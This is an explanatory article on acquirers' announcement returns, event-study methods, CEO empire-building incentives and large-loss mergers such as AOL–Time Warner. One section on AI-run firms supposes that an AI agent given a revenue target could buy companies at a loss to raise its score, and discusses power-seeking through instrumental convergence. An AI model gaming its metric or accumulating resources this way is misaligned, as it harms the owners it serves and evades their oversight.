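# Acquirers' share-price reactions and serial acquisitions as evidence of empire-building

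## What is an announcement return, and how could it reveal empire-building?

In a takeover, one company (the acquirer or bidder) buys another (the target). To persuade the owners of a publicly traded target to sell, the acquirer usually has to offer more than the market price, and the excess is called the takeover premium. Paying it can make sense when the two firms are worth more together than apart, for example because they can close a duplicate head office or sell each other's products. This extra value is called synergy. The acquirer's owners gain if the synergy exceeds the premium and lose if it is smaller.

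When a listed company announces an acquisition, its own share price moves, and often falls. Economists measure this movement with the announcement return, which is the change in the acquirer's share price around the announcement minus the change expected from the market's movement. Most read it as investors' estimate of the deal's net present value (NPV), or what the deal is worth to the acquirer today after subtracting the price. Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020), in *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, reviewed three leading finance journals from 1972 to 2021 and found that 92 percent of the articles measuring value creation in acquisitions used the announcement return, 202 articles in all.

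Some economists interpret a fall in the acquirer's share price at the announcement as a sign of empire-building, which means expanding a firm because size benefits its managers, though not its owners.

### Why managers may want a larger firm

Shareholders own a listed company, but hired managers run it, and their interests differ. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, a paper about firms with more cash than profitable uses for it, pointed out that growth gives managers control of more resources and tends to raise their pay. Firms that reward middle managers with promotions also need growth to create new posts. Growth can also make a chief executive's job more secure. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Management entrenchment*, argue that CEOs who expand the firm in directions that suit their own talents become costlier to replace, because their advantage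 over a successor then applies to a bigger business.

Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005), in *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay*, describe a case in which a pay package can reward a bad deal. A CEO serves for two periods and receives 1 percent of the firm's shares at the start of each. During the first period, the CEO can make an acquisition, paid for in new shares, that doubles the number of shares. Suppose, for example, that the firm is worth $100 million and the deal would cost existing shareholders 10 percent of their value. The CEO's first grant falls from $1 million to $0.9 million, but the second is now 1 percent of twice as many shares, so its value rises from $1 million to $1.8 million. The deal leaves the CEO $0.7 million better off. On these assumptions, the CEO gains from any deal that costs shareholders less than a third of their value. A CEO who already holds a large stake loses more from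 a bad deal, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

The evidence on actual pay mostly fits. Bebchuk and Grinstein found that, among CEOs with similar past stock returns, the quarter whose firms had issued the most new shares over three years earned about a third more than the quarter whose firms had issued the fewest. They also found that pay did not drop when firms shrank. In *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance*, Harford and Li (2007) found that the CEO was better off after three quarters of the mergers that left the acquirer's shareholders worse off, counting salary, new grants, and the shares and options the CEO already held. According to the University of Washington's *CEOs reap financial benefits from mergers regardless of stock performance* (2007), new grants of stock and options more than made up for the losses on those the CEOs already held.

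Chicago Booth's *Building an Empire* describes research by Christopher Avery, Judith Chevalier and Scott Schaefer, who found no effect of acquisitions on CEOs' salaries or bonuses in the late 1980s. They had no data on stock and options, so their result is compatible with Harford and Li's. They did find a difference in prestige, as 41 percent of the CEOs who made acquisitions gained seats on other companies' boards, compared with 27 percent of those who made none.

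This evidence establishes that there is an incentive to buy companies for higher pay, but it doesn't prove that anyone did so for that reason. As Bebchuk and Grinstein themselves say, running a bigger firm may simply be a harder job that deserves more money.

### How an event study works

An announcement return is measured with an event study, which uses a few days of share prices to estimate how an event changed a firm's value. The method assumes that investors build news into prices almost at once, so researchers don't have to wait years for the accounts. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the idea to a 1933 paper by James Dolley, who looked at 95 stock splits and counted how often the price rose and how often it fell. The modern version dates from the late 1960s.

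1. **Choose the event window.** A three-day window covers the day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after, which matters because companies often release news after the exchange has closed. An eleven-day window runs from five days before to five days after. It catches more leaks, and also more news that has nothing to do with the deal.
2. **Estimate the market model on earlier trading days.** This is a straight line fitted to the share's daily returns and the market's: R = α + β × Rm + ε. Here R is the share's return, Rm is the return on a broad market index and ε is whatever the line leaves unexplained. Beta (β) is how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and alpha (α) is its average return on a day when the market is flat. Ben-David and colleagues fit the line on the period from 361 to 61 trading days before the announcement.
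3. **Subtract the expected return from the actual one.** For each day in the event window, the abnormal return is AR = R − (α + β × Rm).
4. **Add up the abnormal returns.** The sum over the window is the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR, which is the usual name for the announcement return in research papers.

The estimation period has to end before the event window begins. Otherwise, the jump on the announcement day would distort the estimate of normal returns that researchers use to measure that jump.

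Here is an invented acquirer with an alpha of 0.02 percent and a beta of 1.2.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.50% | +0.62% | +0.42% | −0.20% |
| Announcement | +1.00% | +1.22% | −0.38% | −1.60% |
| Day after | +0.40% | +0.50% | +0.30% | −0.20% |
| Sum | +1.90% | +2.34% | +0.34% | −2.00% |

The share price rose slightly over the three days. But the market was climbing, and a share like this one should have gained 2.34 percent, so the announcement return is minus 2 percent.

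A single announcement return is weak evidence. Suppose the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percent on an ordinary day. The sum then has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percent over three days (2 times the square root of 3) and about 6.6 percent over eleven days. A drop of 2 percent could easily happen in a week with no announcement. Averaging over many deals gives stronger evidence because unrelated noise mostly cancels. Across 400 unrelated deals by similarly volatile firms, the standard error of the average three-day return would be about 0.17 percent.

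MacKinlay shows how precise these averages can be, using 600 quarterly earnings announcements by thirty large American companies. On announcement day, shares of firms that beat analysts' forecasts returned an average of 0.97 percentage points more than the market model predicted, while shares of firms that fell short returned 0.68 points less. The standard errors were about 0.1 points, so neither result is likely to be due to chance. Shares of firms whose earnings were close to the forecast hardly moved. Event studies can therefore detect small effects, but earnings are an easy case because the researcher knows beforehand which announcements were good news.

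### What a loss of 2 percent means

Say the acquirer in the table is worth $10 billion. It pays $2 billion in cash for a target that was trading at $1.5 billion, so the premium is $0.5 billion. The synergies are worth $0.3 billion. The acquirer has paid $2 billion for a business worth $1.8 billion to it, so the deal's NPV, which is the synergies minus the premium, is $0.3 billion − $0.5 billion = −$0.2 billion.

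Suppose a company worth $10 billion pays $2 billion for a business that is worth only $1.8 billion to it. The $0.2 billion loss is 2 percent of the acquirer's value, or 10 cents for every dollar spent. If investors recognize the loss at once and nothing else affects the share price, the announcement return is minus 2 percent. Multiplying that return by the acquirer's market value gives the dollar return, a loss of $0.2 billion. If a company worth $100 billion made the same purchase, the dollar loss would be the same, but the announcement return would be only minus 0.2 percent, too small to notice in a single company's share price.

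Meanwhile the target's shareholders receive $2 billion in cash for shares that were worth $1.5 billion, a gain of $0.5 billion. Together, the acquirer's and target's shareholders gain $0.3 billion, which equals the synergy, because the premium only moves money from one group to the other. An index fund that held 1 percent of each company would lose $2 million on the acquirer and make $5 million on the target, for a net gain of $3 million.

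So an acquirer's loss doesn't necessarily mean that the deal destroys value overall. That happens only if the firms are worth less together than apart. If combining them wiped out $0.1 billion, the acquirer would lose $0.6 billion, more than the target's owners gained. To find out whether takeovers are good for the economy, researchers therefore have to add up the gains and losses on both sides.

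The acquirer's return is the relevant one for judging empire-building, because the accusation is that managers spent their own shareholders' money badly. Such a deal can still raise total value. Jensen thought that oil companies' purchases of retailers and mining firms had done some good despite the losses to the oil companies' shareholders, because the cash went to the targets' shareholders rather than into worthless projects.

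### From a falling price to a motive

Reading a fall as evidence of empire-building takes three claims:

1. The price fell because of the deal.
2. The deal loses the owners' money.
3. The managers made the deal for the sake of growth.

Each can be false even if the ones above it are true.

The price may have dropped for another reason. If the acquirer issued a profit warning on the same day, researchers can spot it and leave the deal out. They have more trouble separating out what investors infer from the purchase about the acquirer's existing business. For example, a drug company whose main research project has just failed may buy a rival to fill the gap. Investors who learn of the purchase guess at the failure and cut their estimate of the company's standalone value (what it would be worth without the deal), even though the purchase itself might be good. Ben-David and colleagues argue that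 this sort of news far outweighs any information about the deal in the announcement return. Payment in new shares raises a similar problem, because investors suspect managers of issuing shares when the shares are overpriced.

Even when investors are reacting to the deal, they can misjudge it. They have hours to value synergies that will take years to appear, and they know less than the managers do. The fall in the share price can also understate the loss investors expect. If they think the deal would lose the acquirer $0.2 billion but has only a 75 percent chance of going through, the acquirer's value falls by $0.15 billion on the day. And if they already expected the firm to overpay for something, the share price already reflected part of the loss, which researchers call anticipation. A manager known for empire-building may therefore produce smaller falls than one whose first bad deal comes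 as a surprise.

A manager can lose money on a deal without wanting a larger company. The manager may have simply misjudged the synergies, or may have trusted a private valuation too much over the market price, which takeover research calls hubris. The same loss lowers the share price equally whatever the motive, so researchers need other evidence to tell these cases apart, such as how much of the company the CEO owns.

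Goodyear's purchase of Celeron illustrates most of these difficulties. On February 8, 1983, the tire maker announced that it was buying Celeron, an oil company, for about $800 million, and Goodyear's shares fell 10 percent that day. Mitchell (1991), in *The Value of Corporate Takeovers*, interprets the fall as a correct forecast that Goodyear would have trouble in the oil business. Goodyear had been worth about $2.6 billion at the end of 1982, so shareholders lost about $260 million, or 32 cents for each dollar of the purchase price. A drop that large is unlikely to be noise. But Goodyear's share count also grew by 42 percent during 1983, and some of the fall may have been a response to new shares. The share price also cannot show whether Goodyear's managers wanted a bigger company or sincerely misjudged the oil business.

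### Why the question arises for AI-run firms

All of this research concerns human managers, but AI systems are now becoming involved in the same decisions, so far mostly as advisers. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that company boards use AI to summarize papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. A few firms have gone further. In November 2026 the San Francisco startup Skyfall AI announced that Steve, its network of AI agents, was running three small online businesses that Skyfall had bought, and that Skyfall would spend $2 million on five more. Skyfall picks the acquisitions, and a human owner sets Steve's goals and approves the larger decisions. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business more than doubled its monthly revenue, while another was still 3 percent below its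 revenue at purchase.

Skyfall's stated aim in July was to buy a business and double its revenue within six months. Revenue measures size, and the economist William Baumol suggested in 1959 that human managers pursue sales growth at their owners' expense. An AI system with a revenue target and the authority to buy companies could raise its score by buying them even if it overpaid.

An AI has no bonus or outside directorship to gain, so the usual reasons for wanting a larger firm do not carry over directly, but there may be another. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that certain goals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for achieving a wide range of other goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines whether this would lead AI agents to seek power, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) builds on the idea in its account of corporations run by AI agents. However,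 *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the inference that because power would help many agents reach their goals, they will pursue it.

If an AI-run firm started buying companies for no one's benefit, its owners might have trouble finding out by asking the system for its reasons. A share-price reaction comes from outside investors, who have their own money at stake and can sell without access to the system. But this evidence is available only if the firm's shares are traded, and those of a venture-backed startup like Skyfall are not.

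## Do acquirers' shares usually fall when they announce a purchase?

Across all kinds of deals, acquirers' average share-price return on announcement is close to zero and, in the largest samples, slightly positive. Acquirers usually gain when they buy private companies or divisions of other firms, and usually lose when they buy listed companies. The losses are greatest when a large acquirer pays for a listed company with its own new shares. A fall in an acquirer's share price is therefore a warning sign only if it is worse than the usual reaction to a purchase.

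### The main averages

Michael Jensen and Richard Ruback surveyed the early studies in 1983. *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns* (Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov, 2025) describes the average acquirer return in that survey as positive but small. Target shareholders gained far more, with returns of about 30 percent in tender offers (in which the acquirer bids directly for shares) and 20 percent in negotiated mergers, according to EventStudyTools' guide *Event Studies in M&A Research*.

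In *New Evidence and Perspectives on Mergers* (2001), Andrade, Mitchell and Stafford found that acquirers and targets together gained at the announcement, which they took as a sign that mergers create value. According to EventStudyTools, the combined gain was 1.8 percent. Targets gained 16 percent, while acquirers lost 0.7 percent, too little to rule out chance. A 2008 survey by Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn found that the average reaction for acquirers was near zero and that the reaction was negative for about half of all bidders.

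Acquirers' average share-price reaction is positive in two large samples that include unlisted targets. One is from *Do Shareholders of Acquiring Firms Gain from Acquisitions?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2003), the working-paper version of an influential 2004 article. The other is from Dessaint and colleagues.

| Study | Deals | Period | Window | Average acquirer return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
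| Andrade and colleagues | 3,688 | 1973–1998 | 3 days | −0.7% |
| Betton and colleagues | over 15,000 | 1980–2005 | 3 days | about 0% |
| Moeller and colleagues | 12,023 | 1980–2001 | 3 days | +1.1% |
| Dessaint and colleagues | 23,553 | 1981–2017 | 7 days | +0.97% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of deals. Andrade and colleagues needed share prices for both the target and the acquirer, so their sample included only listed targets. Fewer than a quarter of the targets in Moeller's and Dessaint's samples were listed.

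A few large gains can also pull the average above the typical return. The median acquirer return was 0.36 percent in Moeller and colleagues' sample and 0.33 percent in Dessaint and colleagues', so slightly more than half of the acquirers did better than the market model predicted. For purchases of listed companies, Moeller and colleagues found a median of minus 0.86 percent.

### Who buys what

Moeller and colleagues studied completed purchases by listed American companies. Each deal was worth more than $1 million and at least 1 percent of the market value of the acquirer's assets. They called an acquirer small if its market value would have placed it in the smallest quarter of New York Stock Exchange companies that year. All other acquirers count as large here, so the large group includes many mid-sized firms.

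| Target | All acquirers | Small acquirers | Large acquirers | Total dollar return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | −1.02% | +0.96% | −1.70% | −$256.9 billion |
| Private company | +1.50% | +2.14% | +0.70% | −$7.1 billion |
| Subsidiary | +2.00% | +3.19% | +1.01% | +$45.4 billion |
| All targets | +1.10% | +2.32% | +0.08% | −$218.6 billion |

Large acquirers lost when they bought listed companies, however they paid. The loss was 0.42 percent in cash deals and 2.45 percent in deals paid for entirely in shares. Small acquirers gained on average in every category except purchases of listed companies with shares, where they lost 0.74 percent.

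Bargaining may explain part of the gap between listed and unlisted targets. A listed company has many small shareholders, and each can keep their shares in the hope of benefiting from the gains after the takeover, so the acquirer has to offer them most of those gains in advance. A private company's owner who wants to retire, or a parent company selling a subsidiary because it needs cash, may accept a lower price from a buyer who can pay promptly. But as Moeller and colleagues point out, this explains only why acquirers gain less on listed targets. It doesn't explain why acquirers lose on them, because an acquirer that bargains badly can still walk away.

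### Positive average, negative total

Moeller and colleagues found that acquirers' average return was positive, yet the acquirers' shareholders lost $218.6 billion in total. Both can be true because the average gives small and large companies equal weight. Suppose that nine companies worth $100 million each announce acquisitions and gain 2 percent, while a tenth, worth $50 billion, loses 1 percent. The average return is 1.7 percent, but the nine companies gain $18 million in total and the tenth loses $500 million.

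The real figures follow the same pattern. Small acquirers made 5,503 of the purchases and gained about $8 billion, while large acquirers made 6,520 and lost about $226 billion. The large acquirers' average return was slightly above zero, so the losses must have fallen mainly on the biggest of them.

Averages per dollar spent have the same problem. Moeller and colleagues divided each acquirer's dollar return by the price it paid and found an average loss of 5.9 cents per dollar on listed targets. That average gives a $5 million purchase as much weight as a $5 billion one. The 2,642 listed targets cost about $2.2 trillion altogether, an average of $836 million each, so the total loss of $257 billion comes to nearly 12 cents per dollar. Across all targets, the average deal gained 5.8 cents per dollar, but acquirers as a group lost about 7 cents per dollar on the roughly $3.1 trillion they spent.

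The average percentage return is the better guide to what a typical acquirer can expect, while the dollar total better shows what acquirers' shareholders gained or lost as a group. NBER's *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions* (2003), a summary of the research, warns that results giving small and large firms equal weight may be a poor basis for judging whether acquisitions benefit society. The dollar total for acquirers isn't enough to judge that either, because it leaves out the targets' gains.

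About 95 percent of the total loss came after 1993, mostly from a few very large deals between 1998 and 2001. But acquirers had lost a net $10.4 billion by the end of 1993, and they made a net gain in only five of the 22 years.

If investors had systematically misjudged these deals, the acquirers' later returns might have exposed the mistake. Moeller and colleagues tracked acquirers for three years using two methods. A portfolio of recent acquirers earned almost exactly what a standard model of share returns predicted. But when they compared each acquirer with a non-acquirer of similar size and valuation, the acquirers lagged by 16 percent over the three years. Neither method consistently reversed the ranking of large and small acquirers, and they concluded that the announcement returns were reliable enough. Because the two methods disagree so widely, the later returns support that conclusion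 only weakly.

### How much of the size effect is arithmetic?

One reading of the gap between small and large acquirers is that managers of large companies are more overconfident, or freer to waste their shareholders' money. Schneider and Spalt (2022), in *Bidder and Target Size Effects in M&A Are Not Driven by Overconfidence*, argue that it is mostly a matter of scaling. They write the announcement return as

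announcement return = R × T / B

where R is the acquirer's gain or loss per dollar spent, T is the price of the target and B is the acquirer's market value.

An acquirer's percentage return depends on its size as well as on how much it gains or loses per dollar spent. If two companies, one worth $400 million and the other $4 billion, each pay $100 million for a listed target and lose 8 cents per dollar, the $8 million loss is 2 percent of the smaller company's value but only 0.2 percent of the larger one's. If each then pays $100 million for a private company and gains 7 cents per dollar, the smaller company's return is 1.75 percent and the larger one's is less than 0.2 percent. The smaller company appears worse at buying listed targets and better at buying private ones, although the two are equally good at both.

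Schneider and Spalt found this reversal in about 27,000 American takeovers from 1981 to 2014. In a simple comparison, larger acquirers had lower returns on both listed and unlisted targets, but they also bought larger targets. Among acquirers of similarly sized listed targets, the largest fifth had returns 0.8 percentage points higher than the smallest fifth. With unlisted targets, the largest fifth did about 4 points worse. If the managers of larger acquirers were simply more overconfident or more wasteful, they should have done worse with both.

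The 0.8-point difference only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, but a further test strengthens the argument. On average, acquirers of listed targets gained slightly when they paid cash and lost when they paid in shares. The effect of acquirer size also changed direction between cash and share deals.

Scaling may not be the whole explanation. Moeller and colleagues allowed for the size of the deal relative to the acquirer and still found that small acquirers' returns were 1.55 percentage points higher. Schneider and Spalt reply that their direct estimates of R show no statistically reliable difference between size groups. But R is hard to measure for large companies. An ordinary 2 percent movement in the shares of a $4 billion company is worth $80 million, or 80 cents for every dollar of a $100 million purchase. This noise could hide real differences in the quality of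 deals.

Percentage returns are therefore poor evidence that managers of large companies choose worse deals. Scaling doesn't affect the dollar losses, though.

### Why do investors react worse to payment in shares?

When an acquirer pays in new shares, investors may object to the share issue even if they like the purchase.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and only its managers know whether they are really worth $40 or $60. If they are worth $60, paying for an acquisition in shares means giving up $60 of value for every $50 of the price, so the managers would rather pay cash. If they are worth $40, paying in shares is a bargain. Investors who see an offer in shares therefore lower their estimate of the company's value. This reasoning comes from a 1984 model by Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf, and it applies to any sale of new shares to the public.

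Golubov, Petmezas and Travlos (2015), in *Do Stock-Financed Acquisitions Destroy Value?*, tried to separate the two reactions. They studied 2,576 purchases of listed American companies from 1985 to 2009. Over five days, acquirers that paid cash gained 0.50 percent and those that paid in shares lost 2.29 percent, a gap of about 2.8 points. They also examined 3,212 ordinary share issues, in which a company sold new shares for cash, and found that the issuers' shares fell by 3.16 percent on average. Subtracting that fall from the 2.29 percent loss leaves a gain of 0.87 percent for the purchase itself, slightly better than the gain in cash deals.

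This comparison is rough, because the acquirers that paid in shares were about eleven times as large as the ordinary issuers. The issuers' shares had also risen much more beforehand. Golubov and colleagues made the comparison fairer in two ways:

- **Matching.** They paired each acquirer with the ordinary issuers that most resembled it in size, debt, recent share-price gains and other traits. Depending on whether they used one, ten or fifty issuers per acquirer, the share issue accounted for a fall of 2.5 to 3.2 percent. What remained was a return of between 0.2 and 0.9 percent, statistically indistinguishable from that of the cash deals.
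- **Regression.** They estimated how issuers' traits affected the reaction to a share issue, then applied the result to the acquirers. This attributed a fall of only 1.27 percent to the share issue, so a gap of 1.53 points remained between share and cash deals.

The share issue explains from a little under half of the gap to all of it. The authors think the regression estimate is too low because it extends a pattern found among small issuers to much larger acquirers. When they left out company size, the estimated fall grew to 2.1 percent.

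Both methods assume that the reaction to an ordinary share issue doesn't reflect investors' views on how the company will spend the money. If investors expect managers to waste it, part of the 3.16 percent fall reflects that expectation, and subtracting the whole fall makes the acquisitions look better than they are. Golubov and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used only issues that gave little information about the intended spending, and when they used swaps of new shares for existing debt, which raise no money to spend.

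Short selling may add to the fall. When an acquirer offers to pay in shares, some traders buy the target's shares and sell borrowed shares of the acquirer, to profit from the difference between the target's price and the value of the offer. Their selling pushes the acquirer's price down whatever investors think of the deal. Golubov and colleagues detected this effect but judged that the share issue had a larger one.

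The penalty for paying in shares disappears when the target is private. Moeller and colleagues found that acquirers of private companies had average returns of 1.49 percent when they paid in shares and 1.21 percent when they paid in cash. One possible reason is that a private company's few owners can examine the acquirer closely before accepting its shares, so their acceptance reassures other investors. The owners may also receive a large enough stake to make monitoring the acquirer's managers worthwhile.

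Investors may be wrong to suspect that acquirers offering shares are overpriced. A review by Eckbo describes recent tests that reject the idea of systematic overpricing among acquirers that pay entirely in shares. Because the suspicion can lower the share price even when the purchase is good, a 2 percent fall after an offer in shares is weaker evidence of a bad purchase than the same fall after a cash offer.

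### Has the average changed since the 1980s?

Dessaint and colleagues' yearly averages show no clear trend. They were positive in 34 of the 37 years and ranged from minus 1.8 percent in 1981 to plus 2.5 percent in 1992. But different companies were buying at different times. Half of the acquirers in the sample made their first and last purchases less than about four and a half years apart.

A changing mix of acquirers can hide an improvement, as in this invented example with two firms.

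| | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | +1% | +3% | no deals |
| Firm B | no deals | −1% | +1% |
| Average | +1% | +1% | +1% |

Each firm's return rises by 2 points in a decade, but the average stays at 1 percent because Firm B replaces Firm A, and Firm B's returns are always 4 points lower. The year 2000 is essential because it is the only year in which we can compare the two firms directly.

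Dessaint and colleagues made the same separation with a regression that gives each acquirer its own constant, called a fixed effect. This constant is the bidder-specific component, the part of a firm's return that stays the same in all its deals. The year effects then measure the common component, the change in returns shared by all acquirers. Because the method needs at least two deals per firm, the researchers left out companies that had bought only once. They also adjusted for characteristics such as the acquirer's size, the type of target and the form of payment.

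By 2017, the common component was 5.4 percentage points higher than in the 1980s. It rose by 0.17 points a year on a straight-line fit, while the average bidder-specific component fell by 0.12 points a year after the same adjustments. The raw average had no statistically reliable trend.

To check whether the method itself had created the rise, the researchers shuffled the acquirers' identities among each year's deals and reran the regression, repeating both steps 1,000 times. The rise in the shuffled data was typically 0.06 points a year and never more than 0.09. The rise in the real data therefore depends on following the same firms over time.

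The estimate compares deals with similar characteristics by a firm of unchanged size, so it does not mean that companies' returns improved by 5 points as they made more acquisitions. Larger acquirers tend to have lower returns, and in practice a company's returns tend to decline from one deal to the next. Without the adjustments, the bidder-specific component fell by only 0.04 points a year, so changes in the other characteristics must also have helped keep the raw average flat.

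Dessaint and colleagues argue that the two trends arose because synergies have grown but acquirers have become easier to replace. If a target needs a distribution network that only one company owns, that company can keep much of the synergy, because no rival can match its offer. If the target only needs cash, many companies can provide it, and competition between them passes most of the gain to the target's shareholders. In line with this explanation, targets' returns rose over the period, as did the combined returns of acquirer and target.

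The researchers could not establish why synergies grew. One possible explanation was better corporate governance, meaning closer oversight of managers by boards and shareholders. If better governance had curbed empire-building, acquirers' returns should have improved, but they found no support for this.

Acquirers' returns rose after the financial crisis. EventStudyTools describes a 2017 study by Alexandridis, Antypas and Travlos, which found that acquirers' average returns after 2009 were positive even for listed targets. In purchases worth at least $500 million, acquirers gained about $62 million on average. Dessaint and colleagues found that this improvement had largely reversed by the end of 2017, although that year's average return of 1.17 percent was still above the average for the whole period.

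None of these large samples includes deals from the 2020s. EventStudyTools says the broad patterns still hold in recent data, but the newest general averages it gives come from a 2019 survey by Renneboog and Vansteenkiste. In that survey, acquirers lost 0.83 percent on average, and only 40 percent had a positive return.

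## Why did a few large deals lose so much?

Acquirers' shareholders lost heavily in the merger boom of the late 1990s because of 87 announcements, most of them by companies whose own shares were very expensive. The losses were so large relative to the prices paid that bad purchases can probably explain only part of them. Investors also seem to have decided that the acquirers were worth less than they had thought.

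Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale*, found that acquirers' shareholders lost $240 billion around announcements from 1998 through 2001, or 12 cents per dollar spent. In all of the 1980s, they lost $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar. Targets' gains exceeded acquirers' losses in the 1980s, but not from 1998 through 2001. In the 2003 working-paper version, they found that acquirers of listed targets lost $134 billion more in that later period than the targets gained.

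### Eighty-seven announcements

Moeller and colleagues call a purchase a large-loss deal if the acquirer's market value fell by more than $1 billion, in 2001 dollars, over the three days around the announcement. Seventeen deals met that definition in 18 years, and then 87 did in the next four, including 38 in 2000. Those 87 deals made up 2 percent of all deals in the four years and 43 percent of the money spent.

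| Deals announced 1998–2001 | Number | Acquirers' total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of more than $1 billion | 87 | −$397 billion |
| Gain of more than $1 billion | about 56 | about +$161 billion |
| All others | about 3,990 | about −$4 billion |
| Total | 4,136 | −$240 billion |

The authors emphasize that acquirers would have gained $157 billion without the large-loss deals, but this figure excludes the worst results while keeping the best. If deals that gained more than $1 billion are also excluded, the remaining deals, nearly 4,000 of them, lost about $4 billion in total, which is close to breaking even. During the boom, the large losses totaled about two and a half times the large gains.

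A company worth $50 billion can lose a billion dollars on an ordinary day, so chance might have produced some of these falls. Moeller and colleagues compared each fall with the usual variation in that company's share price, and only four of the 87 were within the normal range. The worst of 4,136 results will always include some extreme ones, but the average fall here was more than five times the standard deviation for a three-day period. Similar firms in the same industries fell by only about half a percent on the same days. When the researchers dropped every deal that coincided with other bad news about the acquirer, but kept those that coincided with good news, the remaining losses still totalled more than $300 billion.

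The acquirers were large, with a median market value of $28 billion, and investors had high hopes for them. One measure of such hopes is Tobin's q, a company's market value (counting its debts) divided by the accounting value of its assets. The median was 3.2 for the acquirers in large-loss deals and 1.5 for other acquirers in the same years. But a high valuation wasn't enough to cause a loss, since the same companies had been valued about as highly when investors welcomed their earlier purchases.

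Investors usually reacted well to the purchases companies made in the two years before their first large-loss deal, and these purchases together added $20 billion to the acquirers' value. Purchases in the two years afterwards reduced it by $110 billion. Moeller and colleagues describe the large-loss deal as a watershed, but part of the contrast comes from their method. They counted from each company's *first* large-loss deal of the period, so the earlier purchases could hardly include a billion-dollar loss, while the later ones could. Still, the average return in the year before the large-loss deal was 2 percent, which is unusually good for companies of this size.

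The acquirers' shares kept falling. An investor who bought into each company after its large-loss announcement would have lost 53 percent between January 1998 and the end of 2002. The same strategy applied to similar-sized firms in the same industries would have lost 14 percent, and the market as a whole lost 5 percent. So investors don't appear to have overreacted to the announcements. The authors advise caution because all these returns come from a single episode.

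### Bad purchases or overpriced acquirers?

On average, acquirers in large-loss deals lost $2.31 for every dollar they spent. A buyer who pays a dollar for something worthless loses only a dollar. A larger loss means that investors expect the purchase to damage the acquirer's existing business, or have lowered their estimate of what that business was worth before the deal.

The average loss per dollar spent exaggerates the problem, because a giant company that makes a small purchase can lose many times the purchase price in market value. Even so, the median loss was 73 cents per dollar, and the 87 deals together lost 46 cents per dollar. The median large-loss deal cost $2.8 billion, and the median fall of 8 percent would reduce the value of a median-sized acquirer by $2.3 billion. If the purchase alone caused that fall, investors must have thought that a business bought for $2.8 billion was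 worth about $0.5 billion.

Moeller and colleagues found little evidence that these acquirers had paid unusually high premiums. In most of their estimates, the premium was 8 to 10 percentage points higher than in other deals, but they usually could not rule out chance. In models of returns, features of the deal and the acquirer, such as payment in shares, explained at most a fifth of the average fall.

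Offers that fell through provide a more direct test. The acquirer's shares should recover after a cancellation if investors disliked the purchase itself, but not by much if they had lowered their opinion of the acquirer. The researchers found only six withdrawn offers whose announcement had reduced the acquirer's market value by more than $1 billion. After the withdrawal, the shares rose by about as much as they had fallen in two cases, showed no reliable change in three, and fell sharply again in one. Each explanation probably applies to some of the deals.

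The authors conclude that, in most cases, the announcement made investors reconsider what the acquirer was worth on its own. If the acquirer's shares were overpriced, they would have fallen sooner or later without the deal, so the part of the loss that corrected the overpricing did not harm long-term shareholders. The $240 billion is therefore a poor estimate of how much value the acquisitions destroyed.

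It doesn't clear the managers, however. Moeller and colleagues think their evidence fits Michael Jensen's argument that a very high share price gives managers unusual freedom, which lets them keep making acquisitions after they have run out of good ones.

### AOL and Time Warner

On January 10, 2000, the internet provider America Online (AOL) announced that it would buy Time Warner, the owner of CNN and Warner Bros., in the largest merger up to that time. Johnson (2000) reported in *That's AOL folks…* that Time Warner's shareholders would receive 1.5 shares in the new company for each of their own and would own 45 percent of it. AOL's shareholders would own the other 55 percent, although Time Warner would at first supply about 70 percent of the profits.

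AOL's offer was worth about $110 per Time Warner share, about 71 percent more than the closing price of $64.75. Before the announcement, AOL was worth about $163 billion and Time Warner about $83 billion, or $246 billion together. Without synergies, AOL's shareholders would exchange their $163 billion company for 55 percent of $246 billion, or $135 billion, a loss of 17 percent. They needed synergies worth about $50 billion to break even, and AOL's finance chief promised synergies of $1 billion a year.

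The table shows the two share prices. Monday's closing prices come from Taulli (2000), in *AOL + Time Warner*, and the later prices, which include after-hours trading, come from Deseret News' *Doubts about deal showing up in AOL Time Warner stocks*. None of the changes are adjusted for movements in the wider market.

| Change since Friday, January 7 | AOL shares | Time Warner shares | Combined value |
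|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −3% | +39% | about +$28 billion |
| Tuesday | −13% | +33% | about +$6 billion |
| Wednesday | −19% | +23% | about −$11 billion |

On Monday the merger seemed to create $28 billion of value for the two groups of shareholders together, but by Wednesday it seemed to have destroyed $11 billion. A three-day window centred on the announcement ends on Tuesday, so whether the deal looks good or bad depends on whether Wednesday is included.

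For AOL's shareholders alone, the reaction was bad on all three days. The generous terms could explain nearly all of the 19 percent fall, since these shareholders would have lost 17 percent if the merger had produced no synergy. Investors may also have been revising their opinion of AOL, whose shares had already dropped by more than a fifth from their December peak. *AOL Time Warner*, a Stanford case study (Barth and Stockton, 2001), reports that analysts expected the merged company to grow by only 15 to 20 percent. The share price can't show how much of the fall came from each cause.

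It also didn't predict the disaster that made the merger famous. A recession and a slump in advertising came soon after the deal closed in January 2001. Fortune's *15 years later lessons from the failed AOL Time Warner merger* (2015) describes how mutual disrespect between the two staffs got in the way of the promised synergies. Some experts had raised the problem of clashing cultures on the first day. But nobody outside AOL could have known about the accounting irregularities that American authorities were investigating by early 2003, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

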